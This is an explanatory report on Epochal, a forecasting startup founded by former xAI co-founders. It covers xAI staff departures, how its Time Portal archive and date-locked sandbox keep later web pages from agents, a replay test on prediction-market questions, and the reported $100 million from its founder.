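All eight other co-founders Musk had recruited had left by the end of March. Szegedy's date below comes from The Next Web, Yang's from DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, and Pohlen's from AI Directory.

| Co-founder | Left | Reason or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Joined OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Joined Morph, an AI startup |
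| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Started an investment firm, and later founded River AI |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Lyme disease; became an informal adviser |
| Tony Wu | 9 or 10 February 2026 | No specific reason reported |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | Reported tension over demands for better models |
| Toby Pohlen | 26 February 2026 | Had led Macrohard for about two weeks |
| Zihang Dai | Week of 9 March 2026 | No specific reason reported |
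| Guodong Zhang | 12 March 2026 | Blamed for the coding product, according to two unnamed people |
| Manuel Kroiss | Exit reported on 25 March 2026 | No specific reason reported |
| Ross Nordeen | 27 March 2026 | No specific reason reported |

Four of the eleven left in the two and a half years before the merger, and seven in the eight weeks after it. A weak coding product can't fully explain that, since Wu had led the reasoning team and Nordeen was Musk's operational right hand. The Next Web argued that xAI's problems must have been organisational, because the company had plenty of money and one of the world's largest training clusters. This is a persuasive but partial explanation, because competition for AI researchers was also fierce. Meta was reportedly offering some researchers up to $300 million over four years, so people with this much experience could leave even a company they liked.

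### What happened to their projects

xAI itself did not last much longer as a separate company. Musk announced in May 2026 that it would be dissolved into SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI, DoNews reported. That month Anthropic, one of the competitors Grok was meant to beat, arranged to use all of the capacity of the Colossus data centre, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison.

Replacing the leaders of the coding effort did not quickly fix it. In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Around that time, Musk told Cursor's staff that his AI company had "fallen behind", according to five unnamed insiders in a report by the technology publication The Information, cited in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026). Musk had forecast a world-leading coding model six months earlier.

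xAI presented Imagine in February as one of its great successes. In November 2026 SpaceX's AI group cut about 60 people, most of the Imagine team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

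## The people Epochal hired and what they built first

### Who has joined

Besides its founders, Epochal has named two people, Alex Bocharoff and Frank Luan, who both worked at xAI. 量子位 describes Bocharoff as a senior machine learning engineer who also worked at Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. Luan led xAI's data scaling team. TEKIOS's *Epochal es una plataforma de agentes de IA que analiza el internet* (2026), a short report from the Spanish news agency Europa Press, lists the same five people. Neither account gives the two men's roles at Epochal or describes what they built in their earlier jobs.

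Epochal's staff also includes former researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Cedar News' *Epochal launches with $100M to help developers train predictive AI models* (2026). 雷峰网 and a Taiwanese article by 林 (2026), *前xAI創始成員成立新創 推「時光入口」助AI模擬歷史預測未來*, repeat the claim. None of the three reports names the researchers or gives a number. The reports may not be independent, because 林 was summarising foreign coverage, mainly Bloomberg's, and the other two give no source.

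None of the jobs listed for Bocharoff and Luan were at the three laboratories. Kroiss did work at DeepMind, but 林 counts these employees separately from the former xAI members. If the claim is right, Epochal has experienced researchers whose names are not yet public.

### How Time Portal keeps later pages out

Time Portal, the "warm-up" that this team built in 90 days, lets an agent search the web of a chosen date, fetch a page as it stood then, and run programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer set to the same date. Developers can connect an agent through the Python and Rust software, a command-line tool, or an MCP server, which uses a common standard for giving models access to tools.

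The rule for fetching pages is strict. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, returns the copy closest to the requested time, even if that copy is slightly too late. Time Portal uses a different rule:

copy returned = latest copy made at or before the chosen time

Suppose the agent's clock reads 14:00:00 and the archive has copies of a page from 11:30:00 and 14:01:12. The Wayback Machine would return the later copy, which is 72 seconds too late. Time Portal returns the earlier one, and if there were no earlier copy, it would report that the page doesn't exist. 量子位, describing Epochal's example, points out that 72 seconds is long enough for breaking news or a lottery draw to reveal an answer.

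Because of this rule, the agent sometimes sees less than a person would have seen. If the page changed at 13:00, a reader at 14:00 saw the new text, but the agent gets the copy from 11:30. The gap depends on how often someone copied the page. Epochal promises precision to the minute only for busy sites, as Constantin and Le Monde Informatique note. A local newspaper's page copied once a month would be about two weeks out of date on average.

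Search results are harder to date than single pages because a search engine also has to rank them. Many engines rank a page partly by how many others link to it. If an obscure article from early 2007 warned about American mortgages and became famous after the crash, a ranking based on today's links could put it first in a search set to 2007. Every result would have the right date, but their order would hint at what happened next. A neural network that matches pages by meaning could introduce the same bias if it was trained on later text. Epochal's safeguards against late pages don't solve this problem, and the launch coverage doesn't explain how Epochal ranks results.

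### The sandbox

An agent often needs to run code, for example to fit a trend to past sales. On an ordinary computer it could use the same code to get around the dated search. 雷峰网 describes four layers of protection:

| Layer | What Epochal changes |
|---|---|
| Clock | The Linux system clock shows the chosen time |
| Operating system | The version of Ubuntu (a common form of Linux), its libraries and its command-line tools date from the period |
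| Software downloads | The package services pip, npm and apt offer only what developers had released by then |
| Network | Every request goes through Time Portal, which returns only earlier pages |

Without the network layer, a one-line program could download today's news. Packages are also restricted because some contain data. For example, a package of election statistics released in 2020 would include results that an agent in 2015 shouldn't know.

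The clock and the old operating system also hide the real year from the agent, which could otherwise find it by typing the command "date" or checking the version of its software. 雷峰网 argues that an agent that learns it is 2026 may stop doing research and answer from what it learned in pre-training.

The article's conclusion that an agent cannot tell the sandbox from the real past is too strong. Ubuntu first appeared in October 2004, so the first eight years of the archive have no matching version, and npm dates from 2010. A well-informed model could also reason that no computer in 1998 could have run a model like itself. Fooling the agent completely is probably impossible for the early years. The sandbox is better suited to the more realistic aim of keeping later pages away from the agent.

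### Searching 1998 as fast as 2026

Epochal's collection runs from 1996 to 2026. According to 量子位, the company tracks more than seven trillion web addresses, and its crawler, the program that collects pages, can fetch more than ten billion pages a day. The engineers aimed for an agent in 1998 to wait no longer for an answer than one in 2026.

They first changed how the database records versions of a page. Such databases often store both a start time and an end time for each version. Whenever a page changes, the software has to add the new version and fill in the end time of the old one. When very many pages change at once, this is slow and prone to errors. Epochal stores only the start time, so the software never has to rewrite an old record. To find the page at a given moment, it looks for the last version that started before then. 雷峰网 reports that this made queries about twice as fast and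 removed half of the complicated code that kept track of versions.

The second change reordered the steps in a keyword search. Suppose the word "recession" appears on a billion pages in the archive, and the archive has only 50 million pages from before 1999.

Time Portal filters by date or by keyword first, depending on how many pages the period has. If a search set to the end of 1998 started with the keyword, it would find all billion matching pages and then discard 95% of them, so it is quicker to pick out the old pages first and look for the word only among those. In a search set to 2026, nearly every page passes the date test, so it is better to start with the keyword.

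Searching by meaning needed a similar change. The software represents each page as a vector and looks for pages whose vectors are close to the query's. To save time, large search engines check only a small share of the vectors, those in the areas that look most promising. With the date set to 1998, almost everything in those areas may be too recent, so the search can miss the few old pages that fit. Time Portal therefore compares the query with every page for periods with little text.

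### Removing near-duplicates

Hundreds of websites may carry the same news agency story, each with its own headline. Storing every copy would waste space and fill the search results with repeats. Epochal finds these copies with MinHash, a method that Andrei Broder developed in the 1990s for the search engine AltaVista. An exact comparison would miss them, because a single changed word makes two texts different.

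The software first cuts each text into overlapping runs of words, here three words long. "Deep Blue beats Kasparov in final game" has five runs, beginning with "Deep Blue beats" and "Blue beats Kasparov". "Deep Blue beats Kasparov in New York" also has five. The two headlines share three runs and have seven different ones between them, so their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43:

similarity = number of runs in both texts / number of runs in either text

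Comparing complete lists of runs would take far too long for a trillion pages. MinHash instead uses a formula to turn each run into a number that looks random, and keeps only the smallest number for each text. Any of the seven runs is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two headlines have the same minimum only if the run with that number is one of the three they share, which has a probability of 3/7. The chance of a match therefore equals the similarity. The software can repeat this with many formulas and count the matches to estimate the similarity without comparing the texts again.

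Two versions of a full agency story might have 500 runs each and share 460, which gives a similarity of 460/540, or 0.85. With 128 formulas, about 109 of the minimums would match, give or take four. The software needs only 128 numbers per article.

Even so, it can't compare every pair of pages. A common solution is to split the 128 numbers into 16 groups of eight and compare two pages only if all eight numbers match in at least one group. Two pages with a similarity of 0.85 pass this test about 99% of the time, and two with a similarity of 0.3 pass about 0.1% of the time. These settings are only an example, because Epochal's own have not been reported. Its engineers rewrote the fingerprinting code in Rust, which made it about ten times as fast on a single processor core, according to 量子位. The filtering removes nearly half of the content, according to 雷峰网.

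A tiny edit can change the fact that matters most to a forecast. If an editor changes one word in a 500-word article, from "leads" to "loses", at most three of its 498 three-word runs change and the similarity is still 0.99. Epochal saves a new version of a page when the main text changes substantially, and ignores changes to punctuation or to the parts of the page around the article. Whether it would save this edit depends on how large a change it counts as substantial.

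### The replay test

Epochal tested the finished system on 347 questions from Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Agents first answered the questions using the ordinary internet, before anyone knew the outcomes. A few weeks later, when the questions had settled, Epochal calculated the error of each forecast. It then had agents answer the same questions three more times, with different access to the web.

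The results below come from 量子位. A correlation of 1 means the errors in the second run rose and fell in perfect proportion to the live ones, and 0 means no such relationship. The third column is √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation. This is the share of the spread in the new errors that remains after using the live errors to predict them.

| Web access in the second run | Correlation with the live errors | Spread left unexplained | Size of the errors |
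|---|---|---|---|
| Time Portal, set to the moment of the live forecast | 0.98 | 20% | About the same as live |
| None | 0.49 | 87% | Clearly larger |
| Today's web | 0.16 | 99% | Almost zero |

The two comparison runs make this a well-designed test. With today's web, the agents could look up the answers, so that run shows what a serious leak looks like. The offline run checks whether the errors matched only because the same model makes the same mistakes every time. The model's habits and the difficulty of the questions were enough for a correlation of 0.49, and adding the pages from Time Portal raised it most of the way to 1. Language models also vary their answers to the same question, so even two live runs at the same moment would probably not correlate perfectly.

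Constantin applies the 0.98 figure to the forecasts themselves, while both Chinese accounts apply it to the errors. These are different calculations, but either would measure how closely the replay followed the live run.

A high correlation alone can't rule out a leak, because it doesn't measure the size of the errors. If the live errors on four questions were 0.04, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a leak halved them all, the correlation would still be 1. The average error in each run would settle this, but the launch coverage doesn't include it.

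Market prices could also have made the test easier. A contract's price is roughly the traders' estimate of an event's probability. If the agents could see that price and stayed close to it, the two runs would agree as long as the archive had the right copy of one page. It would be useful to know whether Epochal hid the prices.

The test also went back only weeks, because Epochal began in 2026 and its agents answered these questions live. The archive is probably at its best for these weeks, when Epochal's own crawler could have been visiting busy sites constantly. A correlation of 0.98 for the autumn of 2026 is no evidence that the archive reproduces 1998, or even 2015, equally well. Nobody can repeat the experiment for those years, because today's agents made no live forecasts then.

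### Why a faithful replay is not a good forecast

The replay test measures whether Time Portal reproduces the conditions of the original forecast, not whether the forecast was good. An agent that answered 90% to every question would make identical errors live and in the replay, for a correlation of 1. If half of the events happened, its average Brier score would be (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 it could get by always answering 50%.

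To measure skill, researchers compare forecasts with the outcomes and with another forecaster. Shastri, Mostafa and Lee, in *TimeSeek*, used the market price as the other forecaster. They had ten leading models make 15,000 forecasts on 150 yes-or-no markets, at five points in each market's life, with and without web search. Their measure was:

skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

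A positive result means the model beat the market. Soon after the markets opened, Anthropic's Claude reached +0.167, so its Brier score was about a sixth lower than the market's. Just before they closed, every model was below −0.7, which means a score more than 1.7 times the market's. Shastri and colleagues attribute the reversal to the amount of information available, which grows from little at first to a lot near the end. Web search improved every model's overall result but made forecasts worse in 12% of the combinations of model and timing. A claim that an agent beats the market is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when it made its forecasts.

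*FutureSim* is closer to what Epochal wants to do. It replays the news from January to March 2026 in order, and agents forecast events they could not have learned about in training. The best agent was right 25% of the time. Many agents were worse calibrated than a forecaster that always gives the same probability. Epochal could run tests like these inside Time Portal, and the results would be much better evidence for its larger ambition than the 0.98.

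### What the model already remembers

The 347 questions also avoided the memory problem that affects most of the archive. The agents first answered them before the events happened, so their training data could not contain the outcomes. If Epochal used the same models weeks later, as 雷峰网 reports, that was still true. This is good for a test of the archive, but it means the result doesn't apply to questions about older events.

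Faisal compares Epochal's method with backtesting in finance, where traders test a strategy on old market data. FutureSearch starts its backtests where the model's training data ends. It gives the example of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose training data ended in June 2025. A tester could ask such a model what would happen to Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York. FutureSearch considers a test invalid if the agent gets even a slight hint about later events.

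By that standard, a model with the same cutoff could use about 17 months of Epochal's thirty years, or 5%. Newer models would have less. The earlier years could still be useful for practising research, such as finding the right documents and weighing conflicting reports.

Epochal's offline run suggests a way to measure the problem. If an agent without web access answered questions about 2008 almost perfectly, it would be relying on memory. Epochal could then drop the questions it had answered from memory, although a partial memory, such as a vague sense that banks did badly that year, would be harder to detect.

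### Where the pages came from

量子位 reports that Ying Sheng, a former xAI colleague who now runs the startup RadixArk, congratulated the founders and called accurate data with timestamps the first step towards predicting the future. Epochal has not explained where it got that data. At ten billion pages a day, its crawler could collect 900 billion in 90 days, close to the trillion Epochal advertises. But a crawler that started in 2026 can only collect what is online in 2026. It may find an article from 1998, but the publisher could have corrected the text or added links to newer stories since then.

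Real copies of web pages from 1998 must come from someone who was saving pages at the time. The Internet Archive has done so since 1996, the first year that Epochal covers, and the non-profit Common Crawl has published large collections since the late 2000s. Epochal may have used either, or bought data from a private company. The matching start date suggests the Internet Archive but doesn't prove that Epochal used it.

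The source of the pages matters for accuracy, because Time Portal's strict rule depends on correct timestamps. It also matters legally, because Constantin's question about licences is still unresolved. Time Portal gives the text of other people's pages to developers, some of whom will pay for it and may use it to train their own models. Publishers that sell access to their archives could object to that even if they tolerate ordinary search engines. The collection may also include pages that their owners have since taken down. A large customer would probably want these issues settled before building a training programme on Time Portal.

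### Other dated-search tools

FutureSearch has its own archive of the web's past, called RetroSearch. For each question, it saves tens of thousands of pages before the outcome is known. Saving them in advance gives it firm control over dates, but an agent can only work on questions that FutureSearch has prepared, whereas Time Portal is meant to work for any question and any date. FutureSearch's current benchmark has 1,907 settled questions. Keenable, which offers Time Machine, is a more direct competitor. Its general web index has more than 100 billion documents, about a tenth of the number Epochal advertises, and developers get 100,000 free requests a month.

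## What is known about Zhang's $100 million and what it can pay for

### One report and its repetitions

The $100 million figure comes from a single article, which Bloomberg published on the day of the launch. Summaries of it differ on whether Bloomberg had one source for the figure or several. Коммерсантъ mentions one source. InternetUA's *ШІ зазирне у минуле інтернету, щоб передбачати майбутнє* (2026) mentions "sources", but InternetUA took its text from another Ukrainian outlet's summary of the Bloomberg article, so the plural may have been introduced in the retelling. Both outlets report that Epochal's representative declined to comment on funding.

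Constantin and 量子位 credit the figure to Bloomberg. Faisal and Cedar News state it as fact without a source. The Cedar News item is probably a copy of a SiliconANGLE report, and its headline describes Epochal as launching "with $100M", which implies that the company already has the money. The item appeared more than five hours after Constantin's article. SiliconANGLE could have confirmed the sum separately, but reporters who do that normally mention it. Most likely, all these writers got the number from Bloomberg, directly or indirectly.

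One report from a major news agency is still decent evidence. Bloomberg's source was probably close to Zhang or the company, but might also have wanted to advertise Zhang's commitment. Recruits and future investors would rely on the figure, so Epochal had a reason to correct it if it was badly wrong, and no correction had appeared by 28 November. The sum is probably about right, but it may be rounded, and the terms attached to the money are unknown.

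### What the figure leaves open

Constantin writes that Zhang "has put in" the money, while InternetUA uses the present tense, "invests". Both paraphrase the same article, so the wording doesn't settle whether Epochal has the full amount or Zhang has promised to pay it in stages. A promise would be worth less if his wealth is mostly in shares, because their price could fall before he sells them.

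If Zhang lent Epochal the $100 million, the founders' stakes are unchanged, the company owes him that amount, and he gets repaid before any shareholder if it fails. If he bought shares, his stake depends on what he and the founders agreed the company was worth before his investment. They could have put off valuing the company by using a convertible note, a loan that turns into shares at a price linked to the next funding round.

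Suppose the three founders started with equal stakes and Zhang then bought new shares for $100 million. If *V* is the agreed value of the company before the purchase, in millions of dollars, then:

Zhang's stake = (*V*/3 + 100) / (*V* + 100)

| Agreed value before the purchase | Zhang | Dai and Kroiss, each |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 67% | 17% |
| $300 million | 50% | 25% |
| $900 million | 40% | 30% |

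On these assumptions, Zhang would own more than half of Epochal at any valuation below $300 million and could outvote the other two together. Issuing shares to employees would reduce all three stakes. The founders may well have started with unequal stakes, and they can agree on voting rights that aren't proportional to ownership. Epochal has not published its valuation or anyone's stake.

### Where the money could have come from

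Nobody has reported how Zhang came to have $100 million. His xAI shares are the most likely source, because he was a co-founder and still worked there when SpaceX bought the company. But this is an inference, because the size of his holding and what he did with it aren't public.

The terms of the merger are better documented. According to Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says*, a Reuters report, investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and some xAI executives could take $75.46 in cash instead. Dividing the second number by the first gives the value of a SpaceX share:

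$75.46 / 0.1433 = $526.59

The Decoder's *Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO* gives a matching price of just under $527 and compares it with the $421 SpaceX had aimed for in a share sale two months earlier.

The merger valued xAI at $250 billion, as Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires xAI* also reported, so a 0.04% stake was worth $100 million. If Zhang had paid almost nothing for his shares and owed about 37% in tax, roughly the top combined federal and Californian rate on long-term gains, he would have needed about $159 million in shares, or 0.064% of xAI, to keep $100 million after tax. Co-founders of technology companies usually receive far more than this, although later funding rounds dilute their stakes and they may lose unvested shares when they leave. Zhang could therefore quite plausibly afford the investment from xAI shares alone.

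The cash option would have been the simplest route. Wang wrote that it was open to some executives, but The Decoder, citing an email obtained by the Wall Street Journal, reported that employees could sell their shares back. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) says there is evidence that some did. Zhang was eligible if the offer covered all employees. Selling about 1.33 million xAI shares would have brought him $100 million before tax, months before Epochal needed it.

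Anyone who took SpaceX shares had to wait longer for cash. TaxProf Blog wrote that the companies seemed to want a tax-free exchange, in which holders generally owe nothing until they sell. SpaceX split each share into five in May, so one old xAI share became 0.7165 new SpaceX shares. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 3 June, gave an expected public offering price of $135 a share. The merger price was about $105 after adjusting for the split, so people who had kept their shares were up 28% on paper. At $135, Zhang would have needed to sell about 741,000 of the new shares to raise $100 million before tax.

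Existing shareholders could not sell at once, because agreements known as lock-ups kept their shares off the market. Musk and some other large holders accepted a lock-up of about a year. For most of the rest it lasted 180 days, with early releases. The percentages below follow from the share counts SpaceX gave for holders who were not insiders:

| Release | Part of the holding |
|---|---|
| After SpaceX's first results as a listed company | 20%, plus 10% if the share price had risen enough |
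| 70, 90, 105, 120 and 135 days after the final prospectus | 7% each time |
| After the results for the third quarter | 28% |
| 180 days after the final prospectus | The remaining 7% or 17% |

The extra 10% could be sold only if the shares closed at least 30% above the offering price on five of the ten trading days up to the first results. Securities law could delay some sales further, to September at the earliest. For outsiders to use the usual exemption for unregistered shares, they had to have held the shares for six months, and SpaceX had to have been filing public reports for 90 days.

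SpaceX listed in June, so the release at 135 days came by mid-November. If Zhang was under the 180-day lock-up and the third-quarter results were out, he could have sold between 83% and 93% of his holding by Epochal's launch on 24 November. In late August, when work on Time Portal had probably begun, he could have sold at most 37%. Raising the full $100 million by selling shares then would have required a holding worth about $270 million or more before tax. Borrowing against the shares would also have been difficult, because the lock-ups restricted pledging them as security.

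If the money came from SpaceX shares, Zhang probably took cash in February or paid Epochal in stages. He could also have started with savings from his salary, money from an earlier sale of xAI shares, or other investments.

The ownership table in SpaceX's filing lists directors, senior executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of shares. Zhang is not among them, but 5% of the main class was worth about $47 billion at the expected price, so his absence doesn't rule out a very large fortune.

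### What $100 million buys in computing

Training an AI model usually means renting thousands of specialised chips (GPUs). Prices vary with the chip, the contract and the month. At an assumed $2 an hour for a chip like Nvidia's H100, the whole $100 million buys:

$100 million / $2 = 50 million chip-hours

50 million / 8,760 hours in a year = about 5,700 chips for a year

At $3 an hour, the number of chips falls to about 3,800. Either number would make a large cluster for a university but a small one for a leading AI company. The 100,000 chips xAI used to train Grok 3 would use 50 million chip-hours in 21 days. Anthropic's contract for computing power from SpaceX costs $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), so Zhang's $100 million would cover less than two and a half days of it.

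DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported a cheaper training run in December 2024. It said the full training of its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours, which it priced at $5.6 million using the same rate of $2 per chip-hour. Epochal could pay for almost 18 such runs. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of earlier research and failed experiments, and repeating the training of a two-year-old model would not produce a frontier model in late 2026.

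Epochal could save most of this cost by starting from a model whose weights anyone can download. But such a model already remembers most of the outcomes. Small models trained only on text from before a chosen date would not, and they are surprisingly affordable. A common estimate of the arithmetic involved is:

number of operations = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

For 10 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, that gives 1.2 × 10²³ operations. An H100 running at about 40% of its top speed performs 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, so the job takes about 83,000 chip-hours and costs $167,000. Twenty models, one for each year from 2005 to 2024, would cost about $3.3 million. But a model of this size would be much worse than a leading one at research and weighing evidence.

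Having agents practice forecasting could cost more than pre-training. The founders want AI to live through tens of millions of yesterdays. If that means 20 million forecasting questions, with eight attempts at each so that the training software can compare them, the agents would make 160 million attempts. At 10 cents of computing per attempt, the total is $16 million. If the agent reads dozens of long pages and each attempt costs $1, the total is $160 million, more than Zhang is reported to have invested. Epochal would then have to use fewer questions, a smaller model or shorter searches.

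Salaries and storage reduce the amount available for all of this. If each of a trillion pages takes up 10 kilobytes after compression, the archive fills 10 million gigabytes. At $20 per thousand gigabytes a month, a typical cloud price, one copy costs $2.4 million a year, and the machines that search it cost extra. Suppose storage and search come to $5 million a year, and Epochal employs 40 people at an average cost of $500,000. These are guesses, but they show how quickly time uses up the money:

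| How long the $100 million has to last | Left for training | Chips in constant use at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $75 million | 4,280 |
| Two years | $50 million | 1,430 |
| Three years | $25 million | 480 |

The money is therefore enough to build Time Portal, train specialised forecasting agents and find out whether the method works. Epochal's long-term plan is to train its own frontier model, which it cannot afford unless it finds a much cheaper way to train one or first earns substantial revenue from Time Portal.

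### What other former xAI staff raised

Igor Babuschkin, another xAI co-founder, raised $1.1 billion, eleven times Zhang's $100 million, for River AI, which helps companies train and keep their own models. According to *River AI raised $1.1bn* (Stanciuc, 2026), the investment firm General Catalyst and AMP PBC led the round four months after River AI was incorporated. On the same assumptions about price, $1.1 billion would pay for about 63,000 chips for a year.

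Humans&, a research laboratory whose founders include the former xAI researchers Eric Zelikman and Yuchen He, raised a $480 million seed round (a startup's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors) in January 2026, at a valuation of $4.48 billion. RadixArk, run by the founders' former colleague Ying Sheng, raised $100 million at a valuation of $400 million. It develops SGLang, software that runs language models efficiently, and has less need to train a large model of its own. If both valuations include the new money, outside investors bought about 11% of Humans& and 25% of RadixArk.

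Epochal thus has as much money as RadixArk, if Bloomberg's figure is right, but its ambition is closer to those of River AI and Humans&. The comparison also suggests that Zhang chose to fund Epochal himself, since investors were quick to back people with his experience. They may have been more cautious about forecasting than about other kinds of AI, but they were funding forecasting startups too. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026) reported in April that Sooth Labs, a forecasting startup founded by former Meta employees, was raising about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million. The investment firm Felicis Ventures was to lead the round, and the other backers included Yann LeCun and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. These investors would get about 15% of Sooth for half the sum that Zhang has put into Epochal.

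### Paying for a company oneself

Outside investors usually want regular news, some say in major decisions and a higher valuation at the next round, often within two years. That timetable is a poor fit for forecasting, because live tests are slow and a few months of good results may be luck. With Zhang's money, Epochal can wait for results without needing an impressive demonstration for its next funding round. It could also start work without months of negotiations. The founders may also have valued control for its own sake after xAI, where Musk could change their jobs within weeks.

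The arrangement is risky for Zhang because his job, his shares and much of his savings may now depend on the same company, whereas an investment firm spreads its money over dozens of startups and expects many of them to fail. It could also be awkward for Dai and Kroiss, who may find it harder to argue for or against an expensive training run when the chief executive is paying for it himself.

Epochal also goes without the checks that outside investors make before they invest. They could have asked for the average forecasting errors behind the replay test, the sources of the trillion pages and the licences for them. A technically expert backer such as Dean might have found a serious flaw, though investors don't always ask good questions and usually keep what they learn private. A valuation set by outsiders also gives recruits some idea of what their shares are worth. Without one, an engineer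 choosing between Epochal and River AI has to rely more on the founders' judgement.

The best-known precedent is SpaceX. Musk put about $100 million of his own money into the company in its early years. Its first three rockets failed, the third in August 2008, and many investors would have stopped paying before then. Musk's money was also running short, and the investment firm Founders Fund put in $20 million that year. The fourth rocket reached orbit in September, and in December NASA awarded SpaceX a $1.6 billion contract. Musk's money allowed the company to keep trying after its early failures, but customers and other investors paid for most of its later growth.

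Midjourney, which makes an AI image generator, accepted no outside investment. Its founder, David Holz, kept the team very small and charged users a monthly subscription. The company was profitable by August 2022, within weeks of opening its test version to everyone. Image generation was easy to sell because customers could judge the result immediately. Customers must wait longer to judge a forecast, so Epochal's best chance of following Midjourney's example is probably to sell access to Time Portal, which other AI developers can use straight away.

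Epochal has announced no paying customers. Neither Constantin on launch day nor Faisal the day after could name an outside investor, and the press had not reported one by 28 November.
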